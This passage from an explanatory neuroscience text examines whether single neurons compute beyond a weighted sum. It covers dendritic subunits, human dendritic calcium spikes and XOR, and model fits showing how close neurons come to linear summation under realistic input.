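A neuron with four inputs shows what such branches can add. Inputs x₁ and x₂ are on one branch, x₃ and x₄ are on another, and every weight is 1. A branch responds only when both of its inputs are active, so g(u) = 1 if u ≥ 2 and 0 otherwise. The soma fires if at least one branch responds. With the inputs written in order, 1 for active and 0 for silent, the neuron fires for 1100 and 0011. It stays silent for 1010 and 0101, because each of these patterns has only one active input per branch.

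No point neuron can do this. To fire for the first two patterns it needs

w₁ + w₂ ≥ θ and w₃ + w₄ ≥ θ

so all four weights must add up to at least 2θ. To stay silent for the other two it needs

w₁ + w₃ < θ and w₂ + w₄ < θ

so the same four weights must add up to less than 2θ. The contradiction arises because each pair of patterns uses every input exactly once (added together, each pair gives 1111), and a weighted sum cannot take account of which inputs were active together.

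Suppose the four inputs signal "red", "round", "green" and "square", and the neuron fires for a red disc or a green square, but not for a red square or a green disc. Romain Cazé, Mark Humphries and Boris Gutkin call this function the "feature binding problem" in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions* (2013). They also simulated a neuron that computes it, with one compartment for the soma and one for a dendrite. Each of the four inputs was a group of 100 neurons firing almost together. With NMDA receptors on the dendrite, the cell fired for the two correct pairs of groups and for none of the other four. They adjusted the synaptic strengths by hand, so the simulation shows that a neuron could compute the function but not that it could learn to.

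Their main result, however, is that a neuron doesn't need dendritic spikes to go beyond a weighted sum. A passive dendrite's response levels off as more of its synapses become active. An extreme version is a branch that responds just as strongly to one active input as to two, so g(u) is u or 1, whichever is smaller. Keep the inputs where they were, but raise the soma's threshold to 2. The neuron now fires only when both branches have an active input:

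| Input pattern | Branches that need both inputs, soma threshold 1 | Branches that saturate at one input, soma threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 + 0 = 1, fires | 1 + 0 = 1, silent |
| 0011 | 0 + 1 = 1, fires | 0 + 1 = 1, silent |
| 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 | 0 + 0 = 0, silent | 1 + 1 = 2, fires |

The saturating neuron's function is also linearly non-separable, again because 1010 and 0101 together use the same four inputs as 1100 and 0011. Such a function could be useful in hearing. If x₁ and x₂ carry signals from the left ear and x₃ and x₄ from the right, the neuron detects sounds that reach both ears at once.

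Cazé and colleagues tested this second function in a realistic model of the cerebellar stellate cell, a small inhibitory neuron whose dendrites sum inputs sublinearly. They connected two groups of 100 neurons to one dendrite and two groups to another. The cell fired significantly more often when the active groups were on different dendrites than when they shared one, although the number of incoming spikes was the same. The cell only approximated the function, because the difference was in its probability of firing.

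*Challenging the point neuron dogma* reports that in simulated fast-spiking basket cells, another class of inhibitory neuron, some dendrites of a cell summed inputs supralinearly and others sublinearly, depending on their dimensions. The cells fired faster when active inputs were spread out than when they were concentrated on a few dendrites, the opposite of what similar simulations of pyramidal cells had shown. The patterns a downstream neuron can read therefore depend partly on its type.

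Saturating branches can also contribute to the red-disc function, but only if the neuron combines their responses so that no single branch can trigger the soma. Suppose instead that each branch could make the soma fire when both of its inputs were active. The joint response on a saturating branch is never larger than the sum of the separate responses, so at least one input on each branch would have to supply at least half the soma's threshold by itself. If those two inputs, one on each branch, were active together, the soma would fire for a wrong pair.

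This can greatly change how many branches a function requires. Suppose a neuron should fire when both inputs in any one of ten separate pairs are active. If each branch responds only when both of its inputs are active, the neuron can use ten branches, one for each pair. Cazé and colleagues' general method for saturating branches uses one branch for every way of choosing one input from each pair. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, branches, but a pyramidal cell has only a few dozen thin ones.

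The number of functions that a single nonlinear subunit adds depends on the number of inputs. Cazé and colleagues searched for the functions that a neuron could compute with one such subunit and a linear sum, counting functions as the same if they differed only in the labels of their inputs. With four inputs, the neuron could compute three new functions, whether the subunit spiked or saturated. A spiking subunit added 89 functions with five inputs and more than 9,000 with six.

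### Why excitatory inputs cannot yield exclusive-or

These gains don't include XOR when all the inputs are excitatory. Cazé and colleagues prove this in a lemma that assumes only that no synapse has a negative weight and that the response functions never fall as their input grows. Their abstract nevertheless mentions XOR as an example of what spiking dendrites let pyramidal neurons compute.

Suppose a two-layer neuron fires when x₁ is active and x₂ is silent, as XOR requires. If x₂ then becomes active too, no branch's total input falls, because x₂ has no negative weights. No branch's response falls either, nor does the total at the soma, so the neuron still fires. But XOR requires it to be silent when both inputs are active. Adding branches doesn't help, because the argument applies to every branch, and neither does making the sigmoids steeper.

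The same argument limits everything else such a neuron can compute. Adding an active input can never turn its output off. Only 168 yes-or-no functions of four inputs have this property, and a point neuron with no negative weights can already compute 150 of them. Nonlinear branches add the remaining 18, which are the two functions above, a third one, and their versions with the inputs relabelled. A point neuron that may use negative weights can compute 1,882 functions. For four inputs, allowing negative weights therefore adds far more functions than nonlinear branches do, although the branches matter more as the number of inputs grows.

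Inhibition provides a way to get XOR in the two-layer model. Let x₁ excite one branch and inhibit another, and let x₂ do the reverse:

y = f( g(x₁ − x₂) + g(x₂ − x₁) )

Here g is 1 when its input is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, and the soma fires if either branch responds. If only one input is active, one branch receives 1 and responds, but if both are active, each branch receives 1 − 1 = 0 and neither responds. The local vetoes of Koch and colleagues could do this kind of subtraction. But negative signals from a cortical area must pass through inhibitory neurons, so the computation would require a small circuit, even though its last step happens within one cell.

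The other solution is a branch whose response falls when its input becomes too strong. The dCaAP, a dendritic spike found in human neurons, has this property, which is why its discovery attracted so much interest.

### Where the model falls short

The simplest two-layer model assigns one function to each thin branch, and the electrode experiments in layer 5 don't quite support that. Inputs more than 80 micrometres apart hardly interacted, but a basal or oblique dendrite can be hundreds of micrometres long. Polsky and colleagues suggested a sliding window instead, in which each synapse interacts most with its near neighbours, much as in Mel's clusteron. A long branch could then contain several overlapping subunits. The formula still roughly fits if j counts short stretches of dendrite, but these share synapses and so are no longer independent.

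Neighbouring branches may not be fully independent. Voltage can fall sharply towards a branch point, but the remaining depolarisation can help open NMDA receptors at synapses on the other side. Polsky and colleagues saw slight supralinearity across branch points with very strong stimuli, which is consistent with this. A cell with 40 thin branches may therefore have fewer than 40 independent subunits, although it could have more if its long branches each contain several.

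Another problem is that g receives only one number, the total input to the branch. In *Location-Dependent Excitatory Synaptic Interactions in Pyramidal Neuron Dendrites*, Behabadi, Polsky and colleagues (2012) found that two excitatory inputs to the same dendrite affect each other asymmetrically, depending on how far each one is from the soma and from the other. Giving near and distant synapses different weights can't capture this, because a weight only sets how much an input adds to the total, and the total doesn't include where each input came from.

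Jadi, Behabadi and colleagues (2014), in *An Augmented Two-Layer Model Captures Nonlinear Analog Spatial Integration Effects*, addressed this by letting each branch apply a sigmoid with several inputs. For a branch with a near stretch and a far stretch, we can write the change as replacing g(u) with

G(u_near, u_far)

where the two totals enter separately. If G depends only on u_near + u_far, this is the original model again. Otherwise, input to one stretch can change how the branch responds to input on the other, for example by lowering its threshold or raising its maximum. A branch of this kind may be able to do more than a hidden unit in an ordinary artificial network, which first reduces its inputs to one weighted sum.

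Behabadi and colleagues suggest that such interactions could let context influence a neuron's response to its main input. They also conclude that fully understanding what a cortical circuit computes requires knowing where on each dendrite its connections lie. This makes it harder to choose a decoder that matches a particular downstream neuron, because even a complete list of the neuron's inputs and their connection strengths would not include which inputs share a branch or their order along it.

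The formula also passes signals only from the branches to the soma, but voltage changes at the soma spread back into the dendrites. *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits* examines this in a simulated CA1 cell, using pairs of synapses on different branches of the apical tuft. A model with signals in only one direction did not fit the responses, but adding feedback between the soma and the branches accounted for most of them. The branches still acted as subunits, but each branch's contribution depended partly on activity in the others.

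Even where the formula predicts firing rates well, it leaves out the timing of individual spikes. Poirazi and colleagues therefore conclude only that a two-layer network may be a useful abstraction insofar as neurons communicate through average firing rates. The rat experiments show that timing can matter, since the same two inputs reinforced each other strongly when they arrived together but not at all when more than 40 milliseconds apart. Researchers have since fitted deeper networks to simulated neurons to capture spike timing as well.

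The experiments also don't show how often real neurons use these abilities. Polsky and colleagues measured responses too weak to make the cell fire, and they stimulated only one or two branches at a time, whereas a neuron in a working brain receives input across the whole tree. What a neuron computes also depends on which inputs share a branch. In the red-disc example, the neuron works because "red" and "round" arrive on the same branch. If "red" and "green" shared a branch instead, the same neuron with the same synaptic strengths would respond to the wrong pairs. Mel's learning rule shows one way a neuron could sort its synapses, but when Polsky and colleagues published their results, they still listed as an open question whether related inputs cluster on the thin branches of pyramidal neurons.

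## Exclusive-or in human cortical dendrites

A single neuron could compute XOR from excitatory inputs alone if it had a dendritic branch whose response fell when its input became too strong. Branches with an ordinary sigmoid response cannot do this. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) recorded such a response in human neurons and then simulated a neuron that used it to compute XOR. Later accounts often don't distinguish the recording from the simulation. Hu and colleagues, for instance, describe the recorded dendritic spike as capable of implementing XOR within a single branch. The review *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* is more precise and attributes the XOR to computational analyses. The recordings are evidence about real neurons, but the XOR result also depends on the modellers' choices.

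### Recording from surgical tissue

Surgeons removed the tissue, mostly from the front of the temporal lobe, while operating on 27 patients with epilepsy and three with brain tumours. It lay outside the seizure focus or the tumour, so Gidon and colleagues presumed it was healthy. They cut it into slices about a third of a millimetre thick and recorded from pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3, which are disproportionately thick in the human cortex.

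The bodies of these large cells were on average about 850 micrometres below the brain's surface, and their apical dendrites reached up into layer 1, the top layer of the cortex. A steady voltage in the dendrite shrank by about 63% for every 195 micrometres it travelled towards the soma. At that rate only 6% would remain after 550 micrometres, so most synapses on the apical dendrite can have little effect on the soma unless something in the dendrite amplifies their signals.

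Gidon and colleagues attached one electrode to the soma and another to the apical dendrite, and injected current into the dendrite. When they injected it near the soma, a strong enough current made the soma fire first, and the spike then travelled back into the dendrite. When they injected it further out, the current often triggered spikes that began in the dendrite itself. Tetrodotoxin, which blocks sodium channels, didn't stop these dendritic spikes in the four cells tested, but cadmium, which blocks calcium channels, abolished them in all five cells tested. The spikes, which the researchers named dendritic calcium action potentials (dCaAPs), last about 4 milliseconds, much less than the calcium spikes of layer 5 neurons in rodents.

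Of 39 cells, 27 fired repeated dCaAPs, at about 4.6 per second, and the other 12 fired only one, at the start of the current. In 17 of 37 cells, dCaAPs triggered single somatic spikes, never bursts. In the other 20, the dCaAPs stayed in the dendrite and the soma did not fire.

### A spike that shrinks as its input grows

A somatic spike has nearly the same size however strong the current that triggers it. A dCaAP was largest when the current only just reached threshold, and stronger currents produced smaller ones. Gidon and colleagues measured this in 12 dendrites, all from cells in which dCaAPs did not trigger somatic spikes, and fitted an exponential curve to each. With the average decay constant, the curve is

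A(I) = A₀ · exp(−(I/I₀ − 1) / 0.39) for I ≥ I₀

where I is the injected current, I₀ is the threshold current and A₀ is the amplitude at threshold, which averaged about 44 millivolts across a larger set of cells. The amplitude falls to 37% of its maximum at 1.39 times the threshold current and to about 8% at twice the threshold. Stronger currents also made the dCaAPs wider, but not by enough to make up for the lost height. Both the threshold and the steepness of the decline differed from one dendrite to another.

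The decline sometimes affected the cell's output. In four of the 12 cells whose repeated dCaAPs triggered somatic spikes, the soma fired less as the dendritic current increased. In one of them, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the soma fire, while weaker and stronger currents did not. When the researchers injected current into the somata of the same cells, firing increased with the current, so the decline must have originated in the dendrite. This is the most direct evidence that the effect can change what a human neuron sends to other cells, though it comes from only four neurons.

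Most of these experiments used steady currents, which are unlike synaptic input. Gidon and colleagues also tried a brief current that rose over 20 milliseconds and decayed over 80, to imitate a barrage of synaptic activity. Here too, stronger currents produced smaller dCaAPs and no somatic spikes.

The researchers modelled a small patch of dendrite to find a possible explanation for why the dCaAP shrinks as input gets stronger. The patch had calcium channels, which let calcium in, and potassium channels, which let potassium out and respond to both voltage and calcium. The model reproduced the shrinking only if the potassium channels kept their sensitivity to both. Stronger input may therefore activate more of the potassium current that opposes the spike. The researchers did not test this by blocking the potassium channels in human cells.

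### From the response curve to XOR

Suppose that two pathways, X and Y, end on the same dendrite and that each supplies 1.1 times the threshold current when active. Assume that the currents add, and count the dendrite as responding if the dCaAP exceeds 20 millivolts. The formula above then gives the following amplitudes, shown beside those of an all-or-none spike with the same threshold:

| Active pathways | Total current (threshold = 1) | All-or-none spike | dCaAP | Does the dCaAP exceed 20 mV? |
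|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 mV | 0 mV | No |
| X only | 1.1 | 44 mV | 34 mV | Yes |
| Y only | 1.1 | 44 mV | 34 mV | Yes |
| Both | 2.2 | 44 mV | 2 mV | No |

The all-or-none spike computes OR and the dCaAP computes XOR. This doesn't contradict the proof that a point neuron cannot compute XOR, because that proof covers only outputs that never fall as the total input rises. The inputs in this example add up as they do in a point neuron, and the only difference is that the dCaAP's output can fall as their sum rises.

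With a cut-off of 20 millivolts, the dendrite computes XOR only if each pathway supplies between 1 and about 1.3 times the threshold current. If each supplied 0.6 times the threshold, neither could trigger a dCaAP alone, but together they would produce one of 26 millivolts, so the dendrite would compute AND. If each supplied 1.5 times the threshold, a single pathway would produce only 12 millivolts, and the dendrite would not respond to any of the four input combinations. A lower cut-off would widen the range for XOR, but the neuron would still have to match the strength of its synapses to the threshold of the dendrite they are on.

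### What the simulation added

Gidon and colleagues stimulated two pathways only in a compartmental model, not in the human cells themselves. This computer model divides a neuron into short electrical sections, and it used the reconstructed shape of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron. The model's dendrites were passive except at one place on the apical dendrite, 550 micrometres from the soma, where the researchers inserted a current designed to have the dCaAP's threshold and width, and to shrink with stronger input. Because they built this response into the model, the simulation could only test what would follow for synaptic input if human dendrites respond this way, not whether they do.

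Each pathway had 25 excitatory synapses in the same region of the apical dendrite, each active 20 times per second. Either pathway alone triggered large dCaAPs, but both together triggered much smaller ones. The voltage in the dendrite, far from the soma, therefore followed the XOR of the two pathways.

To see what happened to the neuron's output, the researchers moved the dCaAP current to 287 micrometres from the soma and raised the number of synapses in each pathway to 35. The soma then fired at these rates:

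| Active synapses | Somatic spikes per second |
|---|---|
| Pathway X | 1.7 |
| Pathways X and Y | 0.54 |
| Pathways X and Y, with inhibition on the far apical dendrite | 1.5 |
| Pathway X, with inhibition on the basal dendrites | 0.25 |

Adding the second pathway cut the firing rate by about two thirds but didn't silence the cell. If the spikes came at random times, the soma would fire at least once in 82% of one-second windows with one pathway active and in 42% with both. A neuron that received this output would have to wait several seconds, or combine the outputs of many similar cells, to tell the two cases apart reliably.

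Surprisingly, inhibitory synapses at least 700 micrometres from the soma, well beyond the dCaAP site, almost restored the firing that the second pathway had suppressed, by making the dCaAPs large again. Excitation in the cortex often recruits inhibition. If two pathways together activated enough inhibitory synapses on the apical dendrite, the neuron could fire about as much when both were active as when only one was, and the XOR would disappear.

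Gidon and colleagues also proposed that the apical dendrite computes XOR with dCaAPs, while the basal dendrites and the fine branches of the tuft compute AND with NMDA spikes, which need several inputs together. In their proposal, the soma combines the results with sodium spikes and can act as AND or OR. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues, 2025) presents the soma as OR-like, firing whenever at least one dendritic input reaches threshold.

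In such a neuron, the output depends on where else the two pathways connect. Suppose X and Y also meet on a basal branch that can make the soma fire when both are active. The apical dendrite makes the soma fire when exactly one pathway is active, and the basal branch makes it fire when both are, so the neuron as a whole computes OR. The neuron outputs XOR only if X and Y do not also meet on such a branch.

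The AND part of the proposal is also uncertain. The review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes recordings in which human neurons were significantly less able than mouse neurons to generate NMDA spikes in their basal and oblique dendrites, probably because human dendrites are thicker.

### Changing inputs and noisy transmission

A useful XOR would have to respond correctly as its inputs change. In *Higher order definition of causality by optimally conditioned transfer entropy*, Kořenek, Sanda and Hlinka (2024) ran Gidon and colleagues' model with changing inputs as a test case for a new measure of causal influence. Each of two inputs could switch between low and high every 250 milliseconds for 100 simulated seconds, and they recorded whether the dendrite fired more than 10 spikes per second in each 250-millisecond window.

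Mutual information shows how closely the dendrite followed XOR. If two independent inputs are each high half the time, neither input alone carries information about their XOR, but together they determine it and carry 1 bit. In the simulation, neither input alone carried detectable information about the dendrite's firing. The pair carried 0.46 bits when the dCaAP current was 550 micrometres from the soma and 0.56 bits when it was 287 micrometres from the soma. An XOR gate with random errors in about 12% of windows would give 0.46 bits, and one with random errors in about 9% would give 0.56 bits.

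Much less of this reached the soma. Kořenek and colleagues measured causal influence as the smallest amount of information that one variable carries about another, across all choices of which remaining variables to hold fixed. The influence of the dendrite on the soma was 0.04. The soma's firing still roughly followed the XOR pattern, but noisily. Low firing rates probably contributed. In Gidon and colleagues' simulation, the firing rate with one active pathway was 1.7 spikes per second. At that rate, a 250-millisecond window contains 0.4 spikes on average, so the soma would often stay silent when XOR required it to fire.

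### Silencing by sustained depolarisation

Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, found a stronger effect at the soma. They simulated neurons with the shapes of three human layer 2/3 neurons and gave the dendrites the same dCaAP current. In most simulations, each synapse received its own random train of input spikes for 900 milliseconds. One active pathway made the dendrite and soma fire. Two active pathways held the dendrite at a high voltage and kept it from producing separate spikes, a state called depolarisation block. The high voltage spread to the soma and stopped it from firing too, although the soma had no calcium channels or synapses.

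The equation for the dCaAP current explains why the dendrite stops spiking. The current is multiplied by a factor

K = exp(−(v + 36) / 11.7)

where v is the dendrite's voltage in millivolts when the dCaAP begins and −36 is the threshold. A dCaAP that begins at −24 millivolts therefore has just over a third of the current of one that begins at threshold. With both pathways active, the synapses keep the dendrite well above threshold, so each new dCaAP starts from a high voltage and is weak.

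Li and colleagues repeated three versions of the simulation 20 times each with different random inputs, at average input rates of 10 and 40 spikes per second per synapse. The full XOR pattern appeared in 18 to 20 of the 20 runs in every condition. It also appeared whether the synapses shared one branch or were spread over several, and in both basal and apical dendrites.

Timing mattered much more than position. When all the synapses in the active pathways fired once at the same moment, the XOR pattern failed every time, because the voltage rose briefly and fell back before it could block further spikes. The test didn't cover synapses firing together repeatedly, as they might during a brain rhythm.

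The simulations also showed a trade-off between the number of active synapses and their input rate. With 140 synapses, the soma fired when each received 10 input spikes per second but was blocked when each received 40. A single very active pathway could therefore silence the neuron, just as two moderately active pathways do. The neuron responds to a middle range of total input, so it computes XOR only if each pathway has a fairly standard level of activity when it is on.

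The 18 to 20 successful runs show that the effect survives random timing, assuming the equation is right. They aren't independent evidence for the equation, which Li and colleagues took from Gidon and colleagues. Placing the current in basal dendrites also goes beyond the recordings, which came from apical dendrites. In their abstract, Li and colleagues call the mechanism "universal", which is too strong a claim to base on three cell shapes with identical electrical properties. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they describe the explanation as derived from a model, say that it still needs direct validation in real neurons, and use the term "XOR-like" because both the inputs and the voltages are graded.

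Recording the soma's voltage could distinguish this mechanism from the one in the 2020 recordings. In those recordings, the soma seems to have stopped firing because the dCaAPs became too small to trigger it. In Li and colleagues' simulations, it stopped because its own voltage stayed too high. Gidon and colleagues never saw the long calcium plateaus that are common in rodent layer 5 dendrites, but this doesn't rule out Li and colleagues' mechanism. In that mechanism, steady input from many synapses maintains the plateau, and injecting current at one place through a single electrode may not have reproduced that input.

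*Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* describes a simplified neuron model that uses the same dCaAP current, with one compartment for the soma and one for the dendrite. The model is intended for chips that imitate neural circuits. Such a design can show that the computation is useful without showing that human neurons perform it.

### Other neurons and other species

Gidon and colleagues concluded that human layer 2/3 dendrites are distinctly more excitable than those of rodents, in which similar steady currents had produced at most one dendritic spike. They added that nobody had described dCaAPs in the cortical neurons of other mammals. In *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) noted that dCaAPs have similarities to calcium spikes in rodent cerebellar neurons and to dendritic spikes in rodent layer 2/3 neurons. They asked whether human and rodent dendrites differ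 in kind or only in degree, and called for comparisons between species using identical methods. Matthew Larkum, corresponding author of the Gidon study, said in a news item from ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, that almost nothing was known about these dendrites in other species, so the human ones could be unusually complex or the rodent ones unusually simple.

Two years later, *High-fidelity dendritic sodium spike generation in human layer 2/3 neocortical pyramidal neurons* (2022) directly compared the same class of neuron in the temporal cortex of humans and rats, using recordings from the soma and apical dendrites. In both species, excitatory input to the dendrite triggered spikes carried by sodium channels over a wide range of input strengths, and these spikes reliably travelled to the soma. The larger human dendrites produced them at more sites, but by the same mechanism.

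Sodium spikes that keep occurring as the input grows would compute something closer to OR than to XOR. The two sets of recordings don't strictly contradict each other, since one neuron could have both kinds of spike, and how common each is may depend on the stimulus, the recording site or the patient. But they give quite different impressions of how a typical human layer 2/3 dendrite behaves, so it is too early to treat the dCaAP as the standard response.

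Rats have a partial counterpart to human dCaAPs in CA3, a region of the hippocampus. Magó, Kis and colleagues (2021), in *Distinct dendritic Ca2+ spike forms produce opposing input-output transformations*, recorded from pyramidal neurons there. About half of the dendrites produced fast calcium spikes that started locally, rose gradually and triggered single somatic spikes instead of bursts. Human dCaAPs share these features, but the XOR argument depends on another one, the decline in amplitude with stronger input.

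### Patients, slices and the living brain

All the human tissue came from people with a neurological disease, and every epilepsy patient was taking medication for it. Disease or drugs could have altered the ion channels. Gidon and colleagues pointed to four neurons from three tumour patients, which also produced dCaAPs. This makes epilepsy a less likely cause of the spikes, but four cells are too few to show that the response curve is the same in both groups. Fişek and Häusser add that patients also differ in age and cognitive condition, and that samples vary in brain area and cell type, which is hard to control for because human tissue is scarce. They also note an apparent discrepancy with another human study, which found that the dendrites of human layer 5 neurons were less excitable than those of rats.

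Slices also lack most of the input that a neuron receives in a working brain. That input could keep the dendrite close to the dCaAP threshold, push it far above it, or add inhibition that changes the response. Larkum acknowledged in 2020 that there was no information about how these dendrites operate when the whole brain is active. So it is unclear how often dCaAPs occur in a living person, or how often two groups of synapses would each be strong enough to trigger one but too strong together.

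The human recordings support a narrower conclusion than the XOR simulations. Some human dendrites have responses that rise and then fall as the input grows, and in a few cells this reduces the neuron's output when the input is strong. A downstream neuron with such a dendrite could in principle compute the XOR of two pathways in one step, which no linear decoder of the same two signals could do.

The brain can also compute XOR without dCaAPs, using a small circuit with inhibitory neurons. Such a circuit relies on mechanisms found in many species and doesn't require each pathway's strength to stay within a narrow range above a threshold. Behaviour that depends on the XOR of two signals therefore doesn't, by itself, show that any single neuron computed it. To test whether one did, physiologists would have to activate two excitatory pathways onto one dendrite, separately and together, while blocking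 inhibition and recording from the soma.

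## How close a whole neuron comes to a weighted sum under natural input

In a working brain, unlike in a slice, input arrives all over a neuron's dendritic tree at once, so the local effects of its branches might average out or change the output only slightly. If so, the point neuron would still be a good approximation, and a linear decoder would be a fair model of the neuron's readout, even though its dendrites are nonlinear.

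### Slices in which inputs add

Even in slices, inputs often add linearly. In 1999 Sydney Cash and Rafael Yuste activated pairs of excitatory inputs at many places on the dendrites of rat CA1 pyramidal cells, and most pairs summed linearly. This happened because active channels in the dendrites boosted the joint response by roughly as much as the loss of driving force reduced it.

Dendritic spines may help a neuron sum its inputs linearly. Araya, Eisenthal and Yuste, in *Dendritic spines linearize the summation of excitatory potentials*, released glutamate onto the basal dendrites of layer 5 cells from mice. Responses added linearly when the glutamate landed on spines, but weakened one another when it landed on the shaft of the dendrite. The thin neck of a spine resists current, which partly shields each synapse from voltage changes at its neighbours.

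Whether inputs sum linearly also depends on their strength. In *Integration of Subthreshold and Suprathreshold Excitatory Barrages along the Somatodendritic Axis*, Oviedo and Reyes (2012) injected currents that imitated barrages of synaptic input into layer 5 neurons. Voltages summed linearly when the barrages were small and supralinearly when they were larger. This agrees with what Polsky, Mel and Schiller found for pairs of inputs on one branch.

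Inhibition can also change how inputs sum. *Precise excitation-inhibition balance controls gain and timing in the hippocampus* (the CA3–CA1 study) reports that excitatory inputs to CA1 cells sum sublinearly when they also activate inhibitory neurons. Earlier work without inhibition had found largely linear summation.

A group of neurons can respond linearly even if its individual neurons do not. Parameshwaran and Bhalla (2012), in *Summation in the Hippocampal CA3-CA1 Network Remains Robustly Linear Following Inhibitory Modulation*, stimulated combinations of inputs to CA1 and measured the spiking of groups of 2 to 10 cells. The groups' responses summed linearly, although each cell has a threshold. For example, if ten cells have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, an input of strength 4 makes four of them fire and an input of strength 7 makes seven fire. The number of cells firing is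 proportional to the input although no single cell's response is, so a group's linear response is weak evidence that its individual neurons are linear.

### A simulated neuron with realistic input

Nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs together with its output in a living animal, so Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, used a detailed model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron from the mouse visual cortex. They adjusted the model's input until its dendritic voltage behaved as it does in recordings from living mice, then tested how simple a formula could predict the voltage at the soma.

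The model neuron had more than 600 excitatory and more than 200 inhibitory synapses. The excitatory inputs formed 13 groups, each with its own preferred orientation of a moving pattern. Inputs in a group switched together between about 5 and 20 spikes per second, and their synapses lay close together on the dendritic tree, both of which favour dendritic nonlinearity. The researchers chose the settings that best reproduced three features of the recordings: how often the dendrite showed long plateaus of high voltage, how quickly its voltage fluctuations died away, and how much time it spent at each voltage.

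The simplest formulas treated the whole dendritic tree as one unit:

v(t) = c · r( Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(t) ) + v₀

Here φᵢ(t) is the spike train of input i with each spike replaced by a brief rise and fall in voltage, wᵢ is the input's weight, and r is a single sigmoid applied to the total. The constants c and v₀ set the scale and the baseline. In practice, each excitatory input had a fast and a slow component with separate weights. The model is a point neuron extended in time, with a graded output.

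The one-unit formula explained about 90% of the variance of the somatic voltage on data not used for fitting, with or without the sigmoid. A formula with 23 units in six layers, arranged like the cell's branches, explained only 91.5%. Ujfalussy and colleagues also varied the firing rates, synchrony and clustering of the inputs. Linear formulas explained at least 80% of the variance in every case and at least 90% whenever the dendrites behaved realistically, and extra layers never added more than two percentage points.

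Two other model cells gave similar results. For a cerebellar granule cell, a small neuron with short dendrites, a linear sum explained 95%. For a CA1 pyramidal cell, one unit with a single nonlinearity explained more than 90%, and a two-layer formula with five units explained more than 95%.

The dendrites' active channels still had a large effect, but mainly on the weights. With these channels removed, including the NMDA receptors, the one-unit formula fitted the cell slightly better, at 95%, but it needed quite different waveforms. In the active cell, each excitatory input produced a larger and longer response. A neuron could therefore depend heavily on its dendritic channels and still compute no more than a weighted sum can.

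### Why a few synapses are a poor guide

The same model shows why slice experiments can mislead. Excitatory synapses contain AMPA receptors as well as NMDA receptors. AMPA receptors are faster and have no voltage-dependent block. Ujfalussy and colleagues made versions of the neuron with different ratios of NMDA to AMPA conductance and tested them with a typical slice protocol, activating up to 40 neighbouring synapses once each, a millisecond apart. The responses were supralinear at a ratio of 2, about linear at 1.25 and sublinear at 0.67.

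Under dense, fluctuating input, the somatic voltages of these three neurons followed almost the same course, apart from a small constant offset, even though the neurons are of different kinds by the usual standards.

Two versions of the neuron differed only in whether their NMDA receptors desensitised, meaning that the receptors responded less after recent use. The two versions behaved alike in the slice-style test because it activated each synapse only once. But under dense input, which activated the same synapses repeatedly, their voltages were only weakly correlated.

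This weakens the evidence from slices both for and against treating the neuron as a weighted sum. Neither strong supralinearity in a quiet cell nor the linear summation that Cash and Yuste found shows how close the cell's output is to a weighted sum in a working brain.

### What 90% of the variance can leave out

Variance explained is one minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the quantity to be predicted. It can be high even when a formula misses exactly the computation that interests us. Take the neuron with two branches that fires for a red disc or a green square. The total that its branches send to the soma is

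f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

Suppose each input is active half the time, independently of the others. The best linear fit is

½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) − ½

The variance of f is 3/8 and the average squared error of the fit is 1/8, so the fit explains two thirds of the variance. Yet it misses the distinction that makes this neuron interesting, because it gives the value ½ both to a red disc (1100), where f is 1, and to a red patch with something green (1010), where f is 0.

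Adding a single curve after the sum, as in the one-unit formula with a sigmoid, doesn't help with this. Replacing the fit with the best function of the number of active inputs raises the variance explained to seven ninths, or 78%, but 1100 and 1010 still get the same value because both have two active inputs.

The figure also depends on how often the inputs are active. If each is active with probability p, the best linear fit explains

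2p / (1 + p)

of the variance. That is 18% when p is 0.1, 67% when p is 0.5 and 95% when p is 0.9. The neuron computes the same function in all three cases. When the inputs are nearly always active, most of the variation comes from one input dropping out, and a weighted sum captures that well. Variance explained is thus a measure of a neuron and its input together.

The percentage of correct answers can mislead in the same way. A point neuron with weights 2, 2, 3 and 3 and a threshold of 6 agrees with the branched neuron on 15 of the 16 input patterns, or 94%. It fails only on 1100, so it responds to the green square but never to the red disc alone.

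A figure of 90% can't rule out such a computation in the layer 2/3 model, though none of this shows that there is one. The missing part may lie partly in large depolarisations, which matter most for firing and which the 23-unit formula predicted better than the one-unit formulas did. Ujfalussy and colleagues found that their formulas did worse the more often the dendrites produced sodium spikes. They attribute most of the unexplained variance to these spikes, which reach the soma as small bumps of varying size.

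### Predicting spikes to the millisecond

A second group set a harder target and got a very different result. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) includes a 2021 paper by Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, who trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal cell. The networks received the cell's input spikes and had to predict whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. The training data came from more than 200 hours of simulated activity, with synapses spread evenly over the dendrites and active at random, at rates that changed from time to time.

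They scored the predictions by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They ran the same procedure on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard point model that adds its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold, and on a version of the layer 5 cell without NMDA currents:

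| Simulated cell | Network that fitted it | Input history used | AUC | Voltage variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | One hidden unit | 80 ms | 0.9973 | 79.8% |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA currents | One hidden layer of 128 units | 43 ms | 0.9913 | 95.0% |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA currents | Seven layers of 128 channels | 153 ms | 0.9911 | 94.6% |

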